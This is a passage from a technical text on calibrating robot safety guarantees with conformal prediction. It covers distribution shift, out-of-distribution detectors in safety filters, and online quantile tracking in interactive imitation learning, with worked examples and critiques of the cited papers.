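A worst-case margin is more useful as a starting point. Both methods with small updates need a first policy that is safe however people react, and stopping and waiting can be that policy. The engineers can then reduce the margin each round, as far as their recordings and their bound on people's reactions allow.

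## When deployment environments differ from the sampled ones

Even a robot that does not affect anyone's behaviour can operate in surroundings that its calibration set does not represent. Its makers may calibrate it in one country and sell it in another, or calibrate it in a simulator and deploy it in real rooms. The rank argument then fails even if the scenarios are independent, because the new scenario's score is no longer equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores.

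### Adding the shift to the risk limit

The simplest repair adds the size of the shift to the risk limit. Suppose the total variation distance between the calibration and deployment distributions is at most eta, so that no event differs in probability by more than eta. For any loss between 0 and 1,

risk in deployment ≤ alpha + eta.

A risk limit alpha of 15% becomes 20% when eta is 0.05. Two distributions this close share at least 95% of their probability, and alpha already covers the robot's losses on the shared part. The other 5% of deployment scenarios can add at most 5 percentage points, even if the robot fails in all of them. The bound holds for every guarantee in the earlier sections, and delta stays the same.

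To guarantee a risk of at most 15% despite a shift (eta) of 5 points, engineers have to calibrate to 10%. With 400 scenarios, this raises the marginal cut-off from the 341st smallest score to the 361st, and the robot asks more questions. If eta is above about 14.75 points, the cut-off is infinite and the robot always asks.

The calibration set contains no information about eta, since engineers would have drawn the same 400 scenarios however much the customers' homes differed from them. Data from deployment can show that eta is large more easily than they can show that it is small. If 30% of the calibration kitchens and 50% of the customers' kitchens are dimly lit, eta is at least 20 points. No list of matching features can prove that eta is at most 5 points, since the homes may differ in something nobody recorded. A team that can label 400 scenarios from its customers' homes would do better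 to calibrate on those.

### Large changes with small effects

Total variation between scenarios can also exaggerate a shift. Sundarsingh and colleagues calibrated their navigation planner on 50 simulated outdoor environments, each with nine trees in fixed positions and midday light. The robot builds a map and gives each cell a set of possible labels, such as "tree" or "person". The target was 90%, and all the label sets were correct in 90.2% of 61 new environments of the same type. The robot completed 96.7% of its missions.

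They then tested the planner in environments with one to ten randomly placed trees and dusk or dawn light. No calibration environment looked like this, so the total variation distance is 100 points, the maximum, and the bound is uninformative. But the share of environments with correct label sets fell by only 10 points, to 80.3%, and mission success fell to 93.4%. Mission success is higher than map correctness because a wrong label far from the robot's route does no harm. These drops amount to six fewer correct maps and two fewer completed missions out of 61, which chance could explain.

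Sundarsingh and colleagues also ran a physical robot with the thresholds from simulation. They report that its route grew from 24.4 to 25.8 metres as the target rose from 90% to 99%. They give no success rates, so these runs don't show how much reliability the robot lost between simulation and reality.

A more useful eta measures the distance between the two distributions of *scores*. Conformal prediction uses only the scores, so a change that doesn't affect their distribution doesn't weaken the guarantee. If the tidying robot moves to homes with different tablecloths, every picture changes, but the predictor may find the right bin as well as before. The distance between the score distributions cannot exceed the distance between the scenario distributions, and may be much smaller. Engineers still need data or assumptions about deployment to bound the score distance.

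### Reweighting by likelihood ratios

Sometimes engineers know how the mix of scenarios will change. Suppose 80 of the tidying robot's 400 calibration homes have children, but half of its buyers do. If the robot fails in 30% of scenarios in homes with children and 11.25% in homes without, its average failure rate is 15% in the calibration set and 20.6% among buyers.

A scenario's *likelihood ratio* is its probability in deployment divided by its probability in calibration. Here it is 50/20 = 2.5 for a home with children and 50/80 = 0.625 for a home without. Weighted conformal prediction weights each calibration score by this ratio. The engineers sort the scores and add up their weights, starting from the lowest score, until the sum reaches 85% of the total. The score where they stop is the cut-off. The total includes the weight of the new scenario, whose score they treat as infinite. If all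 the weights are equal, this method gives the ordinary cut-off.

The robot then meets the 15% limit among buyers, again as a marginal guarantee. In this example, the two distributions differ by 30 percentage points, so the simple bound only limits the risk to 45%, and no finite cut-off would bring that limit back to 15%.

Reweighting uses up data. The 80 homes with children now carry half of the total weight, and by the usual formula, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares, the 400 scenarios count as 256. It also depends on two assumptions that the engineers can't check with the calibration set:

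- Only the mix of homes changes. If families in the new country sort their toys differently, the failure rate in homes with children is no longer 30%, and no weighting by household type corrects it.
- The calibration set covers every type of home. If 5% of buyers live in care homes and the engineers sampled none, the likelihood ratio for a care home is infinite.

The simple bound works better for the second problem because care homes can add at most 5 points to the risk. Engineers can combine the two methods by reweighting for the differences they know about and reserving part of the risk limit for the rest.

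The engineers also need to know the ratios. Sales records might provide them for household types. Another model would have to estimate them for camera images or crowd movements, and its errors would affect the guarantee.

### A planner that generates its calibration data

Instead of reweighting old data, engineers can generate new data for the conditions the robot is in. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, do this for a car among other road users. They assume that something the car can measure, such as traffic density or visibility, largely determines how the environment has changed. They call it the *nuisance parameter*. Their planner works as follows:

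1. Before deployment, the engineers record the errors of a trajectory predictor under several values of the parameter and train a diffusion model to generate such errors for any given value.
2. On the road, the car observes its surroundings briefly and estimates the current value.
3. The diffusion model generates several hundred sets of prediction errors for that value. The largest error in each set, over all time steps and road users, becomes one calibration score after scaling.
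4. The software computes the usual conformal cut-off from these scores and adds a margin for the diffusion model's own inaccuracy.
5. The planner looks for a route that stays clear of every place the other road users could be within that cut-off, and plans again at each step.

Rahaman and colleagues also describe a version that generates whole trajectories, but generating only the errors is faster.

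#### The margin

The size of the margin depends on r, a bound on the distance between the generated scores and the real ones. Rahaman and colleagues allow several definitions of distance. For total variation, the margin is applied by using a higher-ranked score. With 400 scores, a 15% limit and r at 0.05, their formula gives the 361st score, the same as calibrating to 10% with no margin.

Their experiments use the *infinity-Wasserstein distance*, which is the furthest any score has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If no score has to move by more than 0.2, raising the cut-off by 0.2 covers at least as many real scenarios as the old cut-off covered generated ones. This distance suits a shift that makes every prediction slightly worse, where total variation could be close to 100 points. It is unsuitable when a few scenarios become drastically worse, because r then has to cover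 the largest change. A third definition allows both kinds of change, using a higher rank to account for the few scenarios that change drastically and an added distance to account for the rest.

#### What replaces the i.i.d. assumption

The theorem guarantees that the car keeps its safety distance at every step with probability at least 1 − alpha, provided that r bounds the distance and the planner finds a permitted route at every step. A larger margin makes it more plausible that r bounds the distance, but less plausible that the planner will always find a permitted route.

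The real scenario no longer has to come from the calibration distribution, but the guarantee requires a value for r, which Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge can't be determined without prior knowledge. They suggest treating r as a tunable setting or estimating it, either from a few recordings made in the deployment conditions or from the diffusion model's errors on held-out data. For a parameter value without recordings, they pool recordings from the nearest known values, which works if prediction errors change smoothly between them. The theorem takes r as given, so it doesn't account for the chance that the estimate is too low.

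Another weakness of the estimate from the diffusion model's errors is that it doesn't by itself justify the margin used in the experiments. It limits the *2-Wasserstein distance*, which averages the squared movements of the scores, but the margin requires a limit on the largest movement, the infinity-Wasserstein distance. If 1% of scores move by 1 metre and the rest stay put, the 2-Wasserstein distance is 0.1 metres and the infinity-Wasserstein distance is 1 metre.

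#### Tests in a two-lane corridor

The tests took place in ORCA, the crowd simulator from the previous section. A car drives towards two oncoming obstacles, one in its own lane and one in the other. In the original calibration data, both obstacles stay in their lanes. In ten shifted environments, they move slightly faster and head for points near or beyond the centre line. The nuisance parameter is the obstacles' average sideways speed.

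Rahaman and colleagues trained the diffusion model on five of these environments and kept the other five for testing. The training and test environments alternate along the range of shifts, so four of the five test environments lie between two training environments. The tests therefore show that the model can interpolate, but they give little evidence of how it performs outside the range it was trained on.

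With a target of 90%, the planner with fixed calibration data often violated the safety distance when it planned only once, at the start. With generated data but no margin, it still sometimes violated that distance. With either estimate of r, it was almost perfectly safe and kept the intended coverage in all ten environments. Replanning at every step reduced collisions for all versions, even where coverage was poor, so a collision-free drive in these tests is weak evidence that the prediction regions were right.

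Planning a step took about 42 milliseconds without generated data and less than half a second with 500 to 1,000 generated scores. Rahaman and colleagues consider this fast enough for real-time use, but the simulated car's control step lasts only 125 milliseconds, so planning with generated scores may be too slow.

The robot has to observe the nuisance parameter before it acts. A tidying robot could measure the light or count the objects on the table, but it can't measure the owner's sorting rule. Rahaman and colleagues leave two other cases to future work, one where people react to the car and one where conditions change several times during deployment.

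### A robust PAC-Bayes limit

The PAC-Bayes bound for robots that work alone also assumes that training and deployment environments come from the same distribution. Majumdar and colleagues extend it to every deployment distribution whose KL divergence from the training distribution is at most a chosen number B. Engineers first use the ordinary bound to calculate an upper limit on risk in the training distribution. The upper limit on risk in deployment is then the largest q for which a coin that lands heads with probability q has a KL divergence of at most B from a coin whose probability of heads equals the first limit.

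To test this, Majumdar and colleagues changed the obstacles in their wheeled-robot simulation. All cylinders in an environment now have the same radius, between 0.1 and 1.1 metres. Thin cylinders are more likely in training, while every radius is equally likely in deployment. The average radius is 0.11 metres larger in deployment, a difference of 41% of the robot's radius, and the KL divergence between the two distributions is 0.0819. The table shows limits on the collision rate and the rate they measured in 100,000 environments drawn from the deployment distribution.

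| Training environments | Limit without a shift | Limit with the shift | Measured rate with the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10.7% | 27.6% | 8.1% |
| 1,000 | 8.9% | 23.8% | 8.0% |
| 5,000 | 7.0% | 19.7% | 8.2% |
| 10,000 | 6.6% | 18.5% | 8.0% |

With 5,000 or more training environments, the ordinary limit is lower than the collision rate among the larger obstacles. Policies trained directly on the larger obstacles also collided about 8% of the time, so a robot certified at 7.0% would almost certainly have exceeded that limit after the shift.

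The robust limit holds, but it is more than twice the measured rate because it has to cover every distribution within the KL limit, including one that adds mostly environments where this robot crashes. More training data would not close the gap. If the robot's risk in the training distribution is about 5.5%, even unlimited data would leave the robust limit at about 17%.

The simple bound would do slightly worse here. The two distributions differ by about 15 points in total variation, which would raise the 7.0% limit to 22%. A KL limit helps when the original risk is low, because it restricts how much more common a rare failure can become. However, the KL divergence is infinite if deployment includes anything that training could never produce, such as a cylinder with a radius of 1.2 metres. Likelihood ratios have the same weakness.

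Majumdar and colleagues could calculate B because they had written both distributions. For real homes, B is as hard to obtain as eta or r.

### Detecting unfamiliar scenarios

A robot that can't bound how much its environment differs from the sampled ones might still detect an unfamiliar situation and stop. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) builds such a detector into a *safety filter*, software that checks each action a robot or its operator proposes and replaces it if it looks dangerous. The filter relies on a world model, which predicts from camera images what an action will lead to. These predictions can be badly wrong in situations the training data don't cover. In one simulated example, the model predicted that a car driving into an unfamiliar obstacle would jump to a safe place.

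To detect such cases, Seo and colleagues train several small networks to make the same prediction. Their predictions tend to differ more in unfamiliar situations than in familiar ones. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the filter treats the action as a possible failure and switches to a safer one. In an extended version, the robot halts and asks for human help if the predictions for the replacement action also differ by more than the threshold.

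#### A threshold from 30 trajectories

In the hardware test, a robot arm pulls a block from a Jenga tower and puts it on top. Seo and colleagues set the threshold with 30 held-out trajectories, each a complete attempt. As in KnowNo, each trajectory gets a single score. The score is the level of disagreement that 90% of the trajectory's steps stay below. The threshold is the 28th smallest of the 30 scores, because 31 × 0.9 is 27.9, which rounds up to 28.

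On average over calibration sets, at least 90% of new familiar trajectories then have at least 90% of their steps below the threshold. For one particular set of 30, the true share follows a Beta distribution with parameters 28 and 3. Its mean is 90.3%, but the probability that the share is x or less is

435x²⁸(1 − x)² + 30x²⁹(1 − x) + x³⁰,

which equals 5% at x = 0.805. One calibration set in twenty therefore gives a true coverage of 80.5% or less, so that about a fifth of familiar trajectories fail the test instead of a tenth.

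Low coverage mainly wastes time, because the filter interferes with familiar work. Unusually high coverage is more dangerous, because the threshold is lax and lets more unfamiliar situations through. One calibration set in twenty puts coverage above 97%.

The threshold can greatly affect how many unsafe states a filter detects. In a simulated driving task whose training data contained no failures, the calibrated filter detected 95% of unsafe states. When Seo and colleagues raised the threshold by 0.3, the filter detected only 43%.

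#### What a detector restores

The guarantee limits false alarms on familiar trajectories but does not ensure that the detector will catch unfamiliar situations. A detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. Seo and colleagues state that their statistical assurance covers only this component, not the safety of the whole system. The networks can also agree on a wrong prediction.

Suppose 95% of deployment scenarios come from the calibration distribution, where the risk is 15%, and the other 5% are new. Without a detector, the risk could be as high as 0.95 × 15% + 5% = 19.25%. If a detector catches 80% of the new scenarios and a person then takes over without mistakes, the risk is at most 0.95 × 15% + 0.2 × 5% = 15.25%. A good detector can therefore remove most of the added risk. But the 80% is made up for this example, and engineers can't estimate the real detection rate from familiar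 trajectories. They could test the detector on unfamiliar scenarios they design, but the detection rate may be different for the new scenarios customers encounter.

If the detector also flags 10% of familiar scenarios, it raises an alarm in 13.5% of all scenarios, and about 70% of those alarms are false.

The experiments do show that the filter prevents accidents. In a simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three, starting from 1,000 random positions. It failed in 41% of runs without a filter, in 30% with a filter that accounted for only the failures in its training data, and in 20% with the detector added. The share of successful runs rose from 58% to 72%, and in the remaining 8% the robot ran out of time. On the real Jenga tower, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 sequences of actions that had knocked it over, and the filter again allowed fewer collapses with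 the detector than without it.

The robot kept working when the target block had a different colour, but halted when the scene looked very different from its training data. This is sensible, since a change of colour alone does not necessarily make its predictions worse.

The makers can detect a change in deployment by tracking the alarm rate over many scenarios. If a robot that raised alarms in 10% of calibration scenarios now raises them in 30%, its surroundings probably differ from the sample. A steady alarm rate doesn't prove that deployment still matches the sample. For example, a new owner's table may look like hundreds of others, but the owner may sort everything by colour, a rule that nobody in the calibration set used. The detector raises no alarm because nothing in the camera image is unfamiliar, so the robot can learn of the difference only from the owner's answers and corrections.

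## Recalibrating while the user changes strategy

An owner's answers and corrections can also show that they have changed their sorting rule since they got the robot. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) uses this feedback to adjust the robot's threshold while it works. The method, ConformalDAgger, needs no calibration set and does not assume that scenarios are independent or come from one distribution. In return, its guarantee covers the share of misses over a long period of use, not the risk in the next scenario.

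### Imitation learning with a person on call

A small error can take a robot trained by behaviour cloning into a situation that no demonstration covers, where its next error is likely to be larger. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) reduces this problem. The robot runs its own policy, a person (the *expert*) supplies the right actions for the situations it gets into, and the engineers add these examples to the training data and retrain the policy. The original method assumes that the expert's strategy stays the same.

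People don't want to label every step, so either the expert chooses when to step in or the robot chooses when to ask. One common rule, used in EnsembleDAgger, makes the robot ask when several networks trained on the same demonstrations disagree. Like the detector in the previous section, this rule can miss cases where the situation is familiar but the person now wants something else. If the owner used to want the cup on the shelf and now wants it on the table, all the networks may still confidently predict the shelf.

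ConformalDAgger bases the robot's uncertainty on its recent errors instead. At each step, it puts an interval around the robot's predicted action, and the robot asks an expert for help when the interval is wide. The expert's answer shows whether the interval contained the right action, and ConformalDAgger widens or narrows the next interval accordingly.

### Quantile tracking by hand

The rule for adjusting the interval is *quantile tracking*. Each step has a score, which is the distance between the robot's predicted action and the expert's. The interval contains every action with a score up to the threshold, and a *miss* is a step in which the expert's action lies outside it. After each step,

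next threshold = threshold + gamma × (miss − alpha),

where "miss" is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and gamma is the step size. *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (2023) identifies this as proportional control, in which each correction is proportional to the latest error.

In the following invented example, alpha is 20%, gamma is 1 centimetre and the threshold starts at 3 centimetres. A miss raises the threshold by 0.8 centimetres and a hit lowers it by 0.2. The expert changes strategy after the second step, and from then on the robot's predictions are always 4 centimetres off.

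| Step | Threshold (cm) | Robot's error (cm) | Result | Next threshold (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.5 | Hit | 2.8 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 1.9 | Hit | 2.6 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 4.0 | Miss | 3.4 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 4.0 | Miss | 4.2 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 4.0 | Hit | 4.0 |

If the error stays at 4 centimetres, the threshold soon settles into a cycle of 3.8, 4.6, 4.4, 4.2 and 4.0. The robot misses only at 3.8, so it misses in exactly 20% of steps.

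The proof adds up all the updates. The intermediate thresholds cancel, which leaves

last threshold − first threshold = gamma × (number of misses − alpha × number of steps).

In the table, the left side is 4.0 − 3.0 = 1.0, and the right side is 1 × (2 − 0.2 × 5) = 1.0. The threshold stays bounded because it falls whenever it is above B, the largest possible score, where every step is a hit, and rises whenever it is below 0, where every step is a miss. The number of misses therefore stays within (B + gamma)/gamma of its target, a bound that Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) give in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*.

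With B at 10 centimetres, the bound is 11 misses. After 1,000 steps, the robot has missed between 189 and 211 times, or on 18.9% to 21.1% of steps. After 20 steps, it may have missed between 0 and 15 times.

This guarantee involves no delta and makes no assumption about the person, who may react to the robot. It also holds for each household separately. Even the colour-sorter from the first section would get a miss rate near alpha in the long run, because the robot would widen its intervals until it asked that person more often.

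### Feedback on only some steps

Quantile tracking needs to know after every step whether it was a miss, but people don't correct a robot at every step. Zhao and colleagues' *intermittent quantile tracking* changes the threshold only when the expert gives feedback, and it divides the step size by p, the probability of getting feedback at that step:

next threshold = threshold + (gamma / p) × (miss − alpha).

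When p is 0.2, an observed miss raises the threshold by 4 centimetres and an observed hit lowers it by 1 centimetre. Each observed step counts as five steps, much as pollsters give extra weight to people who are hard to reach.

Dividing by p matters when p varies. ConformalDAgger requests feedback more often when its intervals are wide, so uncertain steps are overrepresented in the feedback, and dividing by p corrects for this. If p is constant, dividing by it is the same as choosing a larger step size. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on Amazon's share price, the algorithm received the true price only 10% of the time. Dividing by p gave the same coverage, 90.3%, and the same average interval width as not dividing but using a step size ten times as large.

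The method also requires a known p. Its proof allows feedback to depend on the situation but not on whether the robot is wrong, whereas people often step in because they have seen a mistake. Suppose the expert responds to 40% of misses and 10% of hits, and the software assumes a constant p. The software keeps the miss rate among observed steps at 20%, but the true rate is only about 6%, so the robot is more cautious than necessary. If the expert instead responds to 10% of misses and 20% of hits, the true rate is 33%.

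### Checking Proposition 1

Zhao and colleagues' Proposition 1 limits the gap between the miss rate and alpha. For constant gamma and p, the gap after T steps is at most

(B + gamma/p) / (gamma × T).

As printed, this applies to every run, but the proof in the appendix doesn't establish that. With intermittent feedback, adding up the updates gives

last threshold − first threshold = sum over observed steps of (gamma / p) × (miss − alpha).

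This limits a weighted sum over the observed steps, which excludes unreported misses. To include them, the proof averages over whether feedback arrives at each step while holding the whole sequence of misses fixed. But later misses depend on the threshold, which depends on earlier feedback. If the robot makes the same error twice, and the first is a miss but the second is a hit, the threshold must have risen in between, so feedback must have arrived. Once the misses are fixed, the probability of feedback is therefore no longer p.

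The invented example is a counterexample to the proposition. Suppose p is 0.2, the threshold starts at 3 centimetres and the robot is always 4 centimetres off. According to the proposition, the gap after 20 steps is at most 75 percentage points. But there is a 1.2% chance that no feedback arrives in those 20 steps, in which case the threshold never moves, the robot misses every time and the gap is 80 points.

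Longer runs often violate the stated limit. After 1,000 steps the limit is 1.5 points, but the random timing of feedback gives the miss rate a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, so more than half of all runs would exceed the limit.

The bound holds for the expected miss rate, averaged over the random arrival of feedback. Each step is already a hit or a miss before chance determines whether the expert responds, so dividing by p gives each step the right weight on average. Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2025), in *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback*, describe a closely related method from Zhao and colleagues' appendix as meeting *expected* long-term coverage, and they prove their own bound in expectation too.

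The long-run claim also still holds for single runs. If p never falls below some fixed positive value, the law of large numbers for martingales implies that the miss rate approaches alpha with probability 1. However, the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T, not 1/T as the proposition states.

A changing step size weakens the bound further. Zhao and colleagues set the step size, gamma, according to the largest recent error, so that the threshold moves faster after a large error. If gamma rises once from 0.1 to 1 centimetre, the bound becomes 19 times as large as with a constant gamma of 1 centimetre. In the example, the bound would then be uninformative for the first 285 steps.

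The ConformalDAgger paper reverses the inequality in its definition of a miss for robot actions. Implemented as written, the definition would raise the threshold after hits and lower it after misses.

### A moved cup and a zigzag sponge

Zhao and colleagues tested ConformalDAgger in a simulation where a robot carries a cup to the place its expert prefers. The robot first learned from ten demonstrations with one goal. It then attempted the task twice in each of 15 rounds, and the engineers retrained its policy after each round. In round 5, the simulated expert switched to a different goal. The expert stepped in at random at 20% of steps and answered whenever the robot asked.

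They compared three other methods:

- **EnsembleDAgger** asks when three networks disagree or when a separate classifier predicts that the robot's action will differ from the expert's.
- **SafeDAgger** uses only the classifier.
- **LazyDAgger** also starts with the classifier, but the expert keeps control until the robot's predictions are close to the expert's actions again.

Before the expert changed strategy, ConformalDAgger received feedback at about 20% of steps, nearly all of it from the expert's random interventions. In round 5 the share rose to about 60%, while EnsembleDAgger's stayed near 30%. ConformalDAgger's miss rate peaked at 40% and settled at 20%, compared with a peak of 100% and a final rate of 40% for EnsembleDAgger. After retraining, ConformalDAgger's policy was closer to the expert's new behaviour. LazyDAgger queried the expert even more than ConformalDAgger did. When the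 expert didn't change, or only the robot's starting position did, ConformalDAgger had little or no advantage.

The comparison of miss rates is somewhat uneven because EnsembleDAgger has no calibrated interval. Zhao and colleagues instead used an interval of three standard deviations of its networks' predictions on either side. The number of questions also depends on the interval width above which the robot asks. They tuned this limit so that the robot would ask little before the switch. With a lower limit, both methods detected the new goal, but they also asked at 70–80% of steps in the first round, when nothing had changed. ConformalDAgger was less sensitive to this choice and adapted well over a wide range of limits.

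In the hardware test, a robot arm wiped a marker line off a whiteboard with a sponge. A person steered the arm through 50 demonstrations, moving the sponge straight along the line, and later switched to a zigzag. The robot did the task 25 times before retraining. With ConformalDAgger, it asked for much more help after the switch, up to about 35 time steps in total. With EnsembleDAgger and SafeDAgger, it asked for only slightly more than before. With LazyDAgger, it asked in a similar pattern to ConformalDAgger, but not in every attempt, so it collected less data about the new strategy.

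After retraining, ConformalDAgger's robot wiped in a more distinct zigzag than the others. This comparison is qualitative, and the person changed strategy because the experiment required it. The two tests together are reasonable evidence that ConformalDAgger detects a sudden change of strategy faster than methods that rely on disagreement between networks. They are little evidence of how often a robot would fail in a real home, because Zhao and colleagues measured the distance between the robot's and the expert's actions, not harm or failed tasks.

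### The early misses happen to someone

A limit on the long-run miss rate gives little assurance about the next scenario. Suppose the user's new strategy makes the robot's predictions wrong by 9 centimetres when the threshold is 2.6 centimetres. With feedback at every step, the robot misses eight times in a row before the threshold rises enough to cover the error. With feedback at one step in five, it misses about ten times on average, and more than 18 times in one case in ten. Later hits bring the average miss rate back to 20%, but only after the user has dealt with the early misses. A user who often changes strategy has to deal with a new run of misses after each change.

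A method can meet its coverage target over the long run and still miss many times in a row. In one of Zhao and colleagues' share-price tests, with feedback 10% of the time, coverage was 90.2%, almost exactly on target, but the longest run of consecutive misses averaged 28.8 steps. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) attributes slow adaptation in related methods to their failure to recompute stored errors as new data arrive.

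ConformalDAgger also resets its threshold at the start of every round, so the long run that its guarantee covers starts again each time. Suppose each round in the invented example lasted only five steps, with feedback at every step and the robot always 4 centimetres off. Starting from 3 centimetres, the threshold would miss twice and then hit three times. This 40% miss rate would recur in every round, and only retraining could reduce it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that robots usually work for limited periods, while their guarantee is about the long run.

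A miss is also different from a failed task. Unlike KnowNo, which scores whole scenarios, ConformalDAgger counts single steps. Its misses may be concentrated in the steps the robot takes alone. If the robot gets help at 60% of steps and misses at 20% of all steps, up to half of the steps it takes alone could be misses. The guarantee also applies to each limit of the interval separately. A position in space has three coordinates with two limits each, so with a 10% miss rate for each limit, at least one limit could fail in up to 60% of steps.

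### What a fixed threshold offers after the change

Defenders of online calibration can reply that a fixed calibration set provides no guarantee once the user has changed strategy. In the invented example, a robot that kept its threshold at 3 centimetres would miss at every step after the change, however many earlier scenarios its makers had used to set it. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which calibrates a failure detector for a two-armed robot, similarly notes that its guarantee no longer strictly holds if the operator's behaviour changes, and recommends adaptive calibration or refitting for long deployments.

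The reply is convincing for owners whose habits change, but a threshold that keeps moving can be a disadvantage when habits stay the same. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (2024) proves that with a fixed step size, the method keeps returning useless prediction sets from time to time, either empty or containing every possible answer. If the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, the threshold settles at the right value for i.i.d. data. Once the steps are very small, however, the robot is slow to respond when its owner changes strategy.

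Gui and colleagues calculate when the long-run guarantee disadvantages users who don't change. Over 10,000 i.i.d. steps, a robot with the ideal threshold for an alpha of 20% would miss 2,000 times on average, with a standard deviation of 40. The fixed step size in the example keeps the number of misses within 11 of 2,000. It can do this only by repeatedly moving the threshold away from the ideal value to offset chance variation.

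Gui and colleagues prove that this loss of accuracy can be avoided if the permitted deviation in the number of misses grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of steps. Their method uses ordinary conformal prediction and overrides it only when the number of misses would otherwise leave the permitted range. For i.i.d. data, its accuracy improves at the same rate as that of ordinary conformal prediction. The long-run guarantee still holds if the user changes. A tighter limit on the deviation always reduces accuracy somewhat. The method assumes that the right answer becomes known after every step, so it would need to be extended for a household robot that gets only occasional feedback.

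### People who adapt to the system

The experts in Zhao and colleagues' experiments changed strategy according to a plan, but real users may change because of what the robot does. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues call this *human-to-AI adaptation* in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025). In their method, the person proposes a set of possible answers, then the AI removes some and adds others. If the owner of a tidying robot suggested two bins for a carrot, the robot might rule out one and add a third.

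A person who learns what the AI is good at may start proposing more or fewer answers, which invalidates an earlier calibration. Noorani and colleagues therefore update two thresholds by quantile tracking. One limits how often the AI removes a correct answer the person proposed, and the other limits how often it fails to add a correct answer the person left out. After each case, the software adjusts only the threshold that applied to the correct answer.

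Both error rates approach their limits whatever the person does, but how quickly each one does so depends on how many cases of its kind occur. Suppose the step size is 0.05 and the person leaves out the right answer in 40 of 400 cases. In one test, Noorani and colleagues allow the AI to fail to add the right answer in up to 70% of such cases. With that limit, the actual rate after these 40 cases could still differ from 70% by 52 percentage points.

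One test of the method used people's recorded answers to noisy photographs. To simulate adaptation, it first treated the two most popular answers to each photograph as the person's proposal, and later the three most popular. With online thresholds, the results stayed close to their targets, while with fixed thresholds they drifted away and did not recover. This shows that the method can handle such a change, but nobody in the test was reacting to the AI.

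Some evidence suggests that people react even to a system that stays the same. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which 201 people made the same choice in five rounds and were told after each round what an AI had predicted. The AI's prediction policy was fixed, but its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% as participants changed their behaviour. Freezing a robot's policy and recalibrating it with first-time users may therefore not be enough, because regular users can keep changing.

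People can also adapt within a single task. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) studies interactions that last several turns. The AI's suggestions influence the person's next proposal, so the paper rules out calibration in advance and relies entirely on online updates.

All these updates require someone to reveal the right answer at least some of the time. An owner may answer the robot's questions but never comment on what it does without asking. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case. At each step, the system either makes a prediction or asks for the answer, and it gets no feedback on its predictions. It asks at random, so the answers are a fair sample of all steps, including those when it would have been confident.

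The system asks about 100 times over 1,000 steps and about 400 times over 8,000. Its expected coverage falls short of the chosen target by an amount that shrinks at the same rate as the share of steps on which it asks. The proof allows an adversary to choose the situations and right answers, but the whole sequence must be fixed in advance. It therefore covers an owner who changes strategy for reasons unrelated to the robot's behavior, but not one who changes in response to it.
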